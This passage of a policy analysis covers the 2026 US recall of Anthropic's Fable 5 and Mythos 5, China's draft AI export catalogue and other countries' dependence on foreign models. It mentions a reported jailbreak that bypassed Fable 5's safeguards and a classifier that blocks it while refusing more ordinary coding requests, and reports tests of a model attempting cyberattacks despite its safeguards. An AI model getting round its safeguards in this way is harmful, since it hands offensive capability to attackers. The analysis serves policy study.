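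Anthropic then repeated the work in Amazon's report with other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but anyone with Amazon's report could check it because the models were all available to customers. If the result is right, the bypass added almost no risk, because customers could still get the same capability from other models after Fable 5 was switched off.

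The best defence of the directive is that officials couldn't have known this on 12 June. A technique that unlocks one harmless behaviour may unlock others, and Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so switching the model off for a few days to check seems reasonable. The government has published no evidence against Anthropic's tests, and if they were as clear as the company claims, keeping the model off for another two weeks is harder to justify.

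### The terms of restoration

The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also refuses more ordinary coding and debugging requests. Anthropic says CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and found both versions extraordinarily strong. That would suggest the safeguards had not been the main problem.

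The political terms went further than the technical ones. Sobhan reports that in a letter seen by Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had promised to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. He said on X that the aim was to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026).

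Anthropic's own list of commitments is more specific. Officials get early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. Anthropic will also provide staff and computing power for government tests, and share its misuse reports with the government before publishing them. Some of this continued earlier cooperation with CAISI. The directive concerned two models, but the commitments made when it ended also cover Anthropic's later models.

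Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The proposal scores a technique on four criteria:

- how far it takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many different offensive tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily someone could find it

Amazon's technique would score near zero on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right. An agreed scale wouldn't bind the Commerce Department, but it would help people judge whether a future recall was out of proportion.

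### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, two weeks after the directive and the same day Mythos 5 partly returned. At the government's request, it launched the limited preview instead, which Sam Altman announced as "bad news", according to the Center for American Progress. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

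The government's request had no known legal force, and it didn't come from the voluntary framework, which agencies had until August to complete. In July, HSF Kramer still described the framework's procedures and definitions as unsettled. OpenAI may have complied partly to protect its other business with the government, and it had also just seen what happened to Anthropic.

### The unpublished framework

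The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline and presented it to leading AI companies at the White House three days later. It then declined to publish the framework. The executive order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that the administration had no duty to share every unclassified document with the public.

Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered model must be closed-source (its developer doesn't publish the weights), be state-of-the-art, and pose national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define the last two criteria. Officials from several agencies share the review. They asked companies for models as close to launch as possible, so the framework probably gives officials little information about what companies use internally in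 the months before launch.

During the 30 days, the model has to stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it and limited access even for the company's own employees. A review could therefore slow development as well as delay release, because a company that relies on its newest model to help build the next one might have to go back to an older model for a month. Without these limits, however, the model would remain in wide use inside the company while officials were still deciding whether it was safe.

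People who disagree about most other things have complained about the secrecy. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, and Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute, who fears a secret licensing regime. By September, a left-right coalition was asking the White House to publish the framework, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The White House had not published it by mid-October, when Conner listed the open questions.

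Six companies have since agreed to a second layer of voluntary controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to hire external auditors of model safety by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January. These measures cover how companies supervise their models but don't specify what the government will accept at launch.

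### Whether voluntary review is licensing

A licensing system forbids an activity unless an authority has permitted it. The framework is not a licensing system by that definition, because a developer can decline to take part. The June directive was one, at least for all foreign users of two models. The dispute is over whether the framework and the directive together amount to a licensing system.

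The Center for American Progress concedes that no single step created a licensing system but argues that the steps add up to one. The administration had recalled one company's models and then asked the next company to hold back. A developer preparing a launch now has to consider that refusing to cooperate could lead to a recall. The pressure may be stronger on companies that sell to federal agencies or hope to. TechTarget (2026) doubts that review is really optional for them.

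Supporters of government control can point to the developers themselves. Amodei had asked for mandatory testing two days before the directive arrived. On the evening it arrived, Anthropic complained that the process wasn't statutory, transparent or based on technical facts, but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. Christakis (2026) writes in *The Anthropic episode* that the directive may have answered a legitimate cybersecurity concern, though it may also have been disproportionate. Even the Center for American Progress acknowledges that another administration might have done the same.

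It is also reasonable to keep the benchmark secret, because a public threshold would show rivals which skills the NSA worries about, and a developer could tune a model to score just below it. That reasoning doesn't apply to the rest of the framework, since officials could publish who conducts a review, how a company can object and what happens after 30 days without revealing any test questions.

Lawyers disagree about whether export law covers hosted models. The regulations control the release of technology and software, but someone who uses a hosted model receives answers, not weights. One argument for coverage is that a user could collect enough answers to distil the model. An essay in the Harvard Law Review rejects this argument by comparing hosted models with object code, the machine-readable form in which companies sell most programs. Selling object code doesn't count as a controlled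 release of the design behind it, even though an expert could laboriously work that design out from the code. The essay argues that distillation should be treated the same way.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another basis, that a single answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop another controlled item. The essay replies that Commerce's letter didn't mention individual answers or name any such item, and imposed the licence requirement on the models themselves. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) nevertheless found the government's authority plausible, although the facts were unclear. According to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), his larger complaint is that no coherent legal framework governs when officials may use this power or what standard they must apply. Anthropic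 complied and the controls ended after 18 days, so the legal question remains open.

The competitive objections concern both foreign and domestic rivals. War on the Rocks warns that each unpredictable pause pushes companies and governments towards Chinese models, which are cheaper and nearly as good. Lawfare cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, where Chinese open-weight models had less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. That rise began well before the June shutdown, so the shutdown can't explain much of it, and OpenRouter's users probably care more about price than a bank or a ministry does. The data does show that customers who want to leave have alternatives.

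Domestic rivals complain that only large companies have seen the rules. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that a smaller developer that wasn't briefed would have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms. Some open-weight developers, whose models can't get reviewed, told Nolan they fear that their models will look second-rate if customers come to regard review as a mark of government approval.

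On balance, US control over hosted frontier models is closer to an unpredictable veto than to a licensing system. The veto can delay a launch as a licence requirement can, but developers have no published standard to meet and no established way to appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it the worst version of licensing for that reason. This assessment rests on two cases from a single month, and a long run of launches without interference would weaken it.

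Most of the proposed remedies would make the power more formal. War on the Rocks proposes the kind of standing review body that the executive order was written to avoid. The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, judicial review and a possible override by Congress. A bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, would move oversight to a civilian-led federal framework. Thierer's colleagues at R Street object to the power itself, arguing in *The Fable Fiasco* that all software has vulnerabilities that need patching, so a government that can recall a model over any one of them can recall every model.

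### China's draft export catalogue

Since 2001, China has kept a list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. On 16 October 2026, in Announcement 48, the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed 40 additions, 23 of which concern AI. According to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, the draft would ban the export of 6 of these AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17.

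The entry on large models covers their "core technology", which includes weights, source code, architecture and methods of training. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) sets out three thresholds. A licence is necessary if a model meets any one of them:

- training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks in the global top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export

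The first threshold doesn't yet affect anyone. ChinaTalk (2026), citing Epoch AI's estimates, puts the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the limit. The limit is the same as the one in the Biden administration's rules on AI, which China's ministry may have had in mind when it referred to international practice.

Four Chinese models exceed the second threshold, including Kimi K3 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. Z.AI's delayed GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, would also exceed it. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Alibaba also plans models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

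A model can pass the second threshold while staying far below the first because of a design called mixture of experts, which uses only a small part of the model for each piece of text. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per active parameter for each token. One of the Qwen models has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which, going by its name, 95 billion are active at a time. It would reach 10²⁶ operations only after about

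10²⁶ / (6 × 95 × 10⁹) ≈ 175 trillion tokens.

If all 2.4 trillion parameters were active, training on about 7 trillion tokens would be enough to reach the limit on operations. A limit on operations alone would therefore miss the large models that Chinese companies build when they are short of chips, which use only some of their parameters at a time.

The third threshold is the vaguest. According to ChinaTalk, models could be ranked by overall performance, specialised skills, number of requests worldwide, safety, training efficiency "or others". A fairly weak model could therefore qualify because it is popular. The draft does not specify whose rankings count, and published rankings often differ.

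Other entries depend on a model's training data or capabilities. The draft prohibits the export of models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese law, and requires a licence for those trained on "important data", whose leak could endanger national security or the economy. A model trained on important data is exempt from the licence requirement if such data made up no more than 0.1% of its training data and it meets several other conditions. The draft also prohibits exporting AI that generates and disguises malicious code if it meets certain benchmarks and could attack critical systems. AI that finds software vulnerabilities would need a licence above a certain level of performance, so a company like 360 might need permission to sell a tool like Tulongfeng abroad.

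### Hosted use, overseas servers and open weights

The draft's treatment of a model depends heavily on how it reaches a foreign customer. Suppose that a company has built a model with 3 trillion parameters, has not published it and used no sensitive data to train it. Akin's and The Straits Times' accounts imply the following:

| How foreigners get the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
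| They send requests to servers in China through an app or API | Outside the controls |
| The company runs it in its own data centre abroad | An export, but the licence may be automatic |
| The company installs it on a foreign cloud provider's servers | An export that needs a licence |
| The company licenses the weights to a foreign customer | An export that needs a licence |
| The company publishes the weights | Eligible for an automatic licence, and outside the controls once public |

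A ministry spokesperson said in Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* that automatic licences let an export go ahead once the company has registered it. The draft would therefore leave most of China's open-weight strategy intact, as long as the ministry keeps granting those licences.

Since 16 October, companies have had to register before they export any of the 40 technologies, and must also register exports already under way. The rule applies when they transfer ownership of a technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or let a foreign entity take ownership or control of it. The ministry can add other cases by notice. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this requirement in earlier revisions and thinks the ministry wants better data before it decides what to license. The form's question about exports made without a contract may be aimed at companies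 that publish weights.

The duty to register a change of control follows the case of Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, but Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a security review. The new rule would let them use export controls to stop a similar sale, even if the company had moved its headquarters abroad.

The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. On 17 November, Jincheng Tongda & Neal still described the catalogue as a proposal and said only the registration duty was in force. Akin also treated the scope of both the controls and the registration duty as unsettled in its analysis of 20 November.

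Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* reports that the ministry wants the proposal to keep malicious actors from using AI against critical systems and to keep AI under human control, and that it denies targeting any country. ChinaTalk is more sceptical and describes the catalogue as a collection of technologies, such as rare-earth processing, that Beijing can use as leverage. Security and leverage probably both played a part. The prohibitions on attack tools fit the ministry's account, but a limit based on popularity or training efficiency has little to do with cyberattacks and looks more like an attempt to protect a commercial lead.

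The link between particular releases and the draft is less clear than in the American case. In Washington, one announcement alarmed officials, and an order followed within two months. Beijing had already added algorithms to the same catalogue in 2020, when the first Trump administration was trying to force a sale of TikTok, and the draft's AI entries appeared with new ones for solar panels and gene therapy. The success of Chinese models abroad gave the ministry technology worth controlling, but the Manus sale may have worried it more than any release did.

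### The two systems compared

The American review framework and the June directive rest on different powers, so the table treats them separately.

| | US review framework | US directive of June 2026 | China's draft catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A classified cyber benchmark; reportedly only closed, state-of-the-art models | A reported jailbreak | 10²⁶ operations, 2 trillion parameters or a global top-ten place; other entries cover sensitive data and cyber tools |
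| What counts as export | Not relevant, since review precedes release to anyone | Any use by a foreign national, even hosted use inside the US | Transfer of core technology abroad, including deployment on foreign servers; hosted use from China is excluded |
| Who decides | The NSA director decides which models are covered; several agencies review them | The Commerce Department | Two ministries write the list; central and provincial authorities handle licences |
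| Open weights | Reportedly excluded | Not addressed | Exempt once public; automatic licences available for open-source technology |
| Transparency | Benchmark and threshold classified, framework unpublished | Letter, evidence and legal basis unpublished | Draft and thresholds public, with a month for comments; ranking bodies unnamed |
| Legal force | Voluntary | Binding until lifted | Registration binding now, licences only proposed |

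American officials have intervened in hosted use but not open weights, whereas the Chinese draft controls the transfer of weights and exempts hosted use. Each government has mainly targeted the form in which its own companies release their best models. They also disagree about what a user gains from a hosted model. The American directive treated a foreigner's access as an export, which makes most sense if answers can transfer the model's capability. The Chinese ministry excluded the same kind of access from its controls, even though foreign companies could use it to distil Chinese models.

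China's process has been more open so far. A Chinese developer can read two of the three thresholds and count its model's parameters, while an American developer has to ask the NSA whether its model is covered.

### Evasion and misuse

An American developer can avoid the framework by declining to take part or by publishing the weights. Few companies would give away their best product to escape a month's review, so the exclusion of open models matters more for models slightly behind the frontier. Even so, it is odd that the one form of release nobody can reverse gets the least scrutiny. The framework doesn't cover Chinese open-weight models at all, though American officials worry a good deal about them.

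The greater danger in the American system is misuse by officials. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly gives one political party early access to a model, or holds back one company's launch while allowing a competitor backed by the president's family to go ahead. People outside the government might not notice if either happened. A rival company could also try to trigger a recall by reporting a flaw. CEPA notes that officials disabled Fable 5 within a day of a company's complaint, although they had reviewed the model before launch.

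Some critics think misuse has already happened. Transformer suspects that the directive was meant to punish Anthropic, which had been fighting the administration over military uses of Claude. Both the court fight and the weak published case against Fable 5 fit that suspicion. The request to OpenAI two weeks later fits less well, because OpenAI had no such quarrel and still had to delay its launch. Fear of what these models could do is enough to explain both decisions, though resentment may have made officials quicker to use a directive, the harsher measure, against Anthropic.

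Chinese companies can work around the thresholds more openly. The number of parameters is a design choice, so a developer could stay below the threshold by building a model with 1.9 trillion. It could also publish a larger model before the catalogue takes effect, since technology already public is exempt. ChinaTalk expects the draft to encourage companies to hurry their releases, which would be a perverse result for a rule meant to improve safety. A company can also earn foreign revenue without a licence by keeping its model on servers in China, though customers may refuse to send sensitive data there.

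Chinese officials could also misuse the vague parts of the draft. They could choose a ranking that puts a particular company in the top ten, or add to the list of exports that companies must register. The automatic licences may matter most in the long run. If the ministry stopped granting them automatically, foreign users would keep the Chinese weights they had already downloaded but might not get the next version.

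## Countries that depend on foreign models

American and Chinese controls matter so much abroad because hardly any other country has a comparable model. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI and produce all fifty top-ranked models, citing an April 2026 index from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

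### How dependence forms

Dependence usually starts with a sensible purchase. A bank, for example, rents a hosted model for its programmers because building one would cost far more. Its staff write instructions that suit the model, check its answers and get its use approved in security and legal reviews. Switching suppliers would mean repeating much of this work, so the bank tends to stay even if a competitor's model is slightly better.

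Ordinary precautions may do little if the provider or its government later ends access. Under the June order, companies that used Fable 5 through a cloud platform lost it at the same time as everyone else. The order bound Anthropic rather than the platforms, so a second cloud supplier would not have helped. Some firms lost access in the middle of a task, and most had no contractual remedy.

Foreign customers have some bargaining power because American developers earn a growing amount of revenue abroad. In *Cut Off*, Leicht thinks they have less than buyers of earlier software did. Microsoft could sell another copy of a program at almost no cost, but every answer from a frontier model uses scarce chips. While the shortage lasts, a developer that loses a customer in Germany can sell the same capacity in Texas.

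The provider of a hosted model also receives whatever its customers send. According to The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model*, India's national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, has tested Claude Mythos only on small datasets because it is wary of exposing sensitive government data to servers over which it has little control.

### Reactions to the June suspension

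The cut-off reached even America's closest allies. Digital Watch's *Anthropic AI restrictions reignite debate over AI sovereignty* cites reports that the cut-off covered Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, which share intelligence with the United States in the Five Eyes alliance. AISI, which had helped test Fable 5, reportedly lost access too.

Al Carns, a British MP who had resigned as armed forces minister that week, complained that British researchers had been studying Fable 5, companies had been testing it and hospitals had been piloting it before access was blocked. Geert Wilders, leader of the Dutch far right, wanted the model back and also wanted the Netherlands to develop its own models faster. Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic* reports both statements.

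French politicians from the left to the far right largely agreed that France was too dependent on foreign AI. Journal du Net's *L'Europe s'inquiète après la désactivation de Mythos 5 et Fable 5* quotes the centrist Gabriel Attal comparing Anthropic to the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow shipping route for much of the world's oil. Jordan Bardella of the far-right National Rally wanted more support for the French developer Mistral. Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the left, thought the White House was retaliating against Anthropic and proposed using national savings to build digital infrastructure. The conservative Bruno Retailleau wanted public bodies to buy from domestic suppliers, but he also told Anthropic's chief executive that he would be welcome in Paris. Retailleau was already running in the 2027 presidential election, and statements like these are better evidence of what voters want to hear than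 of what a government will fund.

The European Commission was more careful. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and that the episode showed again why Europe needed technological sovereignty, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

Five days after the order, the G7 leaders had lunch with the heads of the main AI companies in Evian. President Macron argued mostly on commercial grounds, saying that nobody would buy American AI if they feared that someone could shut it off at any moment (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, 2026). He thought it was good that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models but called their reaction "strictly nationalist" (Newsday, 2026). He also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation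 failed.

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, praised American efforts to make companies act responsibly. According to The National (2026), she presented the two sides as complementary, with the United States supplying frontier models and the EU becoming a leading market for industrial AI. Japan's prime minister and South Korea's president also attended the lunch. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, said that democracies should aim to produce the second most capable AI as well as the most capable, since China currently holds second place.

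The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme through which foreign countries or companies could use advanced American models for cyber defence. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes the meeting as inconclusive. The controls ended two weeks later, after negotiations between Anthropic and the Commerce Department.

### What governments did next

Some programmes that could easily be credited to the suspension were already under way. The European Commission had presented its technological sovereignty package earlier in June, including a proposed law to expand cloud and AI infrastructure. Britain had launched a £500 million investment phase of its Sovereign AI Unit in April, and a group of British firms was already planning a national open-weight model, to be ready in late 2026. In India, Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman responded to the announcement of Mythos in April by telling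 banks to protect their systems from it, and the securities regulator set up a task force on such tools in May.

Macron's promise of funding and the diplomacy over access both followed the suspension. Otherwise, the suspension seems to have strengthened existing arguments more than it changed budgets. This is only weak evidence that it had little effect, because a government that decided in June to build its own supply would have made little visible progress by December.

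### Which allies got the restricted models

On 2 June, Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, including some in India that it didn't name. The EU was still seeking access to study Mythos's implications in mid-June, according to The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* (2026). After the suspension, the US government restored access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 US companies and institutions in late June, as The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) reports, before it lifted the controls for anyone abroad.

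Britain's experience shows how quickly the terms of access can change. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that in September the White House asked the two companies not to give AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them. A senior official said Washington wanted to secure American systems first. Leicht had suggested a less defensive motive in the spring: an intelligence agency that secretly exploits software flaws would like to know, before everyone else patches them, which of those flaws a new model can find.

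Anthropic did not give Britain's AISI access to Claude Mythos 5.1, which the company said was available only to a set of US organisations. The restriction wasn't complete, since AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the US administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again share models with AISI before release (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, had lobbied for this. When a reporter asked him how long the arrangement would last, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

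Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, again only to organisations it had verified. Data Ingenious, an email and software company in Jaipur, announced on 21 November that it had access. According to The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company hasn't disclosed its level of access or what it has run so far. Its announcement is therefore weak evidence of how much an Indian firm can actually do with the model. Nine days after the announcement, verified American public-sector teams got Mythos 5.2 on AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud region for US government work, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026). Hosting of this kind might ease worries like CERT-In's about its data, but this access is for American teams.

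Some American politicians want allies to have more access to advanced AI models. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, said after the midterm elections that the administration had been wrong to withhold Mythos from Five Eyes partners, according to HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*.

Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts that such differences will become a system in which each country gets its own version of the same American model. The essay compares this with arms exports, where the United States has sometimes kept the best equipment for itself. However, a provider can weaken or withdraw a hosted model at any time, whereas a fighter aircraft stays much the same after delivery. The events of the autumn fit the essay's prediction only loosely, since Britain lost and regained early access to models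 within weeks, which looks more like improvisation than a settled hierarchy.

### Why open weights win influence

A country that has downloaded a model doesn't need to worry about losing access, because nobody can switch off its copy. It can also keep its data at home and adapt the model to its own languages. Open models can also cost far less to run, as AISI found in its simulated attacks.

In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, analysed the effects abroad of open American models, many of which were then better than most closed models from other countries. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations* predicted that countries able to download good American models might not build their own, that the United States would gain influence over global norms for AI, and that developing countries would use fewer models from countries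 such as China. It also identified the risk that rivals would use American weights for military research.

The reasoning has held up rather well, but China has been the main beneficiary since its developers took the lead in open models. RUSI says that Singapore's national programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen and that Huawei markets DeepSeek's models in Africa and Latin America.

The available figures on adoption count different things:

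| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Over 100,000 derivatives of Qwen by March 2026 | Models that other developers built from Qwen | How many people use them |
| Qwen as the most downloaded family on Hugging Face | Downloads from one site | Whether anyone went on to use the files |
| Chinese open models at about 61% of usage among the top models on OpenRouter in 2026 | Requests through one service | Anyone who runs a model on their own computers |
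| Nearly half of responding Y Combinator companies running most of their production work on open models | Answers to a survey of start-up founders | Which country's models they use |

Only the OpenRouter figure compares Chinese open models with others, and it leaves out models run locally, the use that makes open weights attractive to a government. The start-up survey comes from a letter lobbying for open models. Together, the figures are good evidence that Chinese models are popular with developers, but weak evidence of whether ministries, banks and hospitals use them.

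Beijing's leverage over these users is that its draft export controls could delay future versions of the models. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute warns that the new paperwork could delay or prevent Chinese developers' partnerships with global cloud providers (Shivam, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, 2026). Disrupting those partnerships would affect many users, because few organisations can run the largest models themselves. Moonshot, for example, recommends at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips) to run Kimi K3.

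A downloaded model can also have security problems. AISI and CAISI found in July 2026 that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. A government that suspects a downloaded model of political bias or hidden flaws can at least test and retrain it, though it may miss a flaw it isn't looking for. Running the model locally also avoids most of the data-handling concerns that led governments to restrict DeepSeek's app, because no data has to leave the country.

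### The American offer

The United States also wants foreign countries to build on its technology. Its government offers packages of chips, cloud services and models, and leads Pax Silica, a coalition meant to strengthen AI cooperation among its partners. In late June, The National asked the State Department whether the new restrictions contradicted Pax Silica. A representative replied that "ensuring American technology dominance and protecting critical technologies are not mutually exclusive". The two goals are compatible, but partners can't learn from that reply which models they can count on next year.

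Most efforts to promote open American models come from companies. In March 2026, Nvidia announced the Nemotron Coalition to develop open frontier models with Mistral, India's Sarvam and several American firms. The members share research, data and computing power. In July, Nvidia added the Open Secure AI Alliance, which includes Microsoft, IBM and the Linux Foundation and develops open tools for securing AI systems. Nvidia has an interest in promoting open models because it sells the chips needed to run them.

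American companies disagree about how to treat the Chinese competition. In July, reports that Washington might restrict Chinese open-weight models led Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others to publish a statement defending open weights. They argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. OpenAI and Anthropic were making the opposite case to policymakers the same week. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes a further danger for importing countries. If the United States started to decide which Chinese models its allies' companies may use, it could cut those allies off from their fallback as well as from American models.

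### Four ways to reduce the dependence

The costs in this table come mainly from *Sovereign by necessity?* and are orders of magnitude rather than quotations from suppliers.

| Response | Cost | What the country still depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a national frontier model | Over $1 billion for a single training run by 2027, and $3–5 billion for a cluster of 100,000 chips | Foreign chips, and usually foreign partners | The United Arab Emirates' Falcon models, though they don't match the frontier |
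| Run open weights locally | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Foreign chips, skilled staff and the next version | Singapore's use of Qwen |
| Negotiate guaranteed access | Concessions, such as cheap energy or limits on ties with China | The provider and its government | Britain's early access for AISI |
| Pool resources | €200 billion, which the EU hopes to mobilise | Imported chips and the other members' consent | The EU's planned AI "gigafactories" |

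**Training a national model.** Epoch AI found that the cost of hardware and energy for a frontier model's final training run has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At those rates, a run three years from now would cost between 14 and 43 times as much as today. Better algorithms halve the computing needed to reproduce a given model roughly every eight months, so reproducing a current model would by then take about a twenty-third as much computing. A determined country can therefore afford to train older models, though it may never be able to afford a frontier one. Growth in frontier costs may be slowing, which would make it easier to keep up, but a country would still have to pay the initial cost of catching up.

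Experience so far supports that pessimism. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024 but still needs American chips. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. About 70% of the national projects in the think tank's index have a foreign partner, and four fifths of those partners are American.

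Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin told journalists that Europe must develop and operate capable models of its own because access to American ones can be cut off at any time. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen pointed out that Mistral has fallen far behind in the past two years and that Europe lacks the necessary data centres and power stations. Cheaper national models make more sense for supporting a country's own languages, which the big developers may neglect. Adapting an open model this way costs a few million dollars and would help a school or a clinic, but the result wouldn't replace Mythos.

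Running open-weight models is the cheapest protection against a cut-off, and its main weakness is performance. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. The most serious outcome was running code of the model's choice on the target, which K3 never achieved and the best closed models did for about 20 of the flaws. In a 32-step simulated network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten. The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less out of them than these results suggest.

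A fallback also works only if someone has prepared it. *Sovereign by necessity?* recommends storing the weights domestically, keeping enough chips to run them and regularly practising the switch. A US presidential memorandum of June 2026 similarly tells national-security agencies to use models from several suppliers and keep operational control of their systems.

**Negotiating access.** Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubts that Europe could ever compete with Mythos or Fable 5. He would rather it secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. Leicht describes how an allied country might offer American companies cheap power for data centres on its territory in return for a promise of permanent access to frontier models. If a company broke the promise, the country could cut the power, leaving the company with an expensive,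 useless building. If the US government restricted access, the companies would therefore have a strong reason to lobby against the restriction.

The bargain protects much better against a company than against its government. Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to keep serving foreigners in June, but it complied with the order. Cutting the power would also harm the country itself, which might lose whatever service the data centre still provided. Australia may get to test the idea, since it is one of a handful of countries Anthropic is considering as a second location for training its models.

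An essay in Chicago Policy Review therefore calls for guarantees from Washington itself. An agreement would set out the level of capability each ally gets, when the US government may restrict it and how the ally is protected against sudden withdrawal. In return, allies would report incidents and limit who else could use the models. Some allies have more to bargain with than others. The Netherlands has ASML, which makes the machines for producing advanced chips, and Taiwan has TSMC, which produces most of those chips. The essay notes that the more Washington needs a foreign supplier, the more it will want to build the same thing at home.

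Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment", in which European countries would jointly invest in models, chip design and efficient computing, much as they once combined to build airliners. Pooling money makes a computing cluster more affordable, but the four or five gigafactories the EU plans, with about 100,000 chips each, would together have fewer chips than Colossus 2, a single American data centre with about 550,000. European industry also pays about twice as much for electricity as industry in the United States.

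Governments may find it easier to raise money than to agree with one another. Europe has no unified way of buying AI, and its governments would have to keep financing new models after the first became obsolete. Smaller arrangements are easier to agree on but leave countries more dependent on foreign technology. For instance, the United Arab Emirates financed a supercomputer in India that runs on American chips.

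For most countries, combining local open-weight models with negotiated access seems the best use of a limited budget. The local models can cover ordinary work if the access fails, and neither option requires a country to keep up with the frontier. Chicago Policy Review warns that turning to Chinese AI would replace one dependence with a deeper one. That is a good argument against building on a service hosted in China, but it applies much less to a downloaded model, which a country can keep using while it looks for another supplier.

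### How much a cut-off would harm security

*Sovereign by necessity?* treats access to frontier models as part of a country's cyber defence. Foreign governments can withdraw that access, while attackers can keep using strong models by stripping the safeguards from open weights or opening ordinary commercial accounts under false pretences. A country that lost access could find itself with weaker tools than its attackers. The paper argues that, since such a country can't realistically train a frontier model, it should put the cheaper protections in place and pursue the rest through diplomacy.

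A good objection, supported by the paper's own evidence, is that a few weeks without Fable 5 matter less to a hospital's security than a year of late updates. Most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software and default passwords, and the paper concedes that a pound spent on fixing these almost certainly protects a country more than a pound spent on training a model. Much defensive work, including sorting through logs and reviewing code, doesn't need a frontier model. The paper documents work interrupted by the suspension, but no successful attack on anyone who had lost the model.

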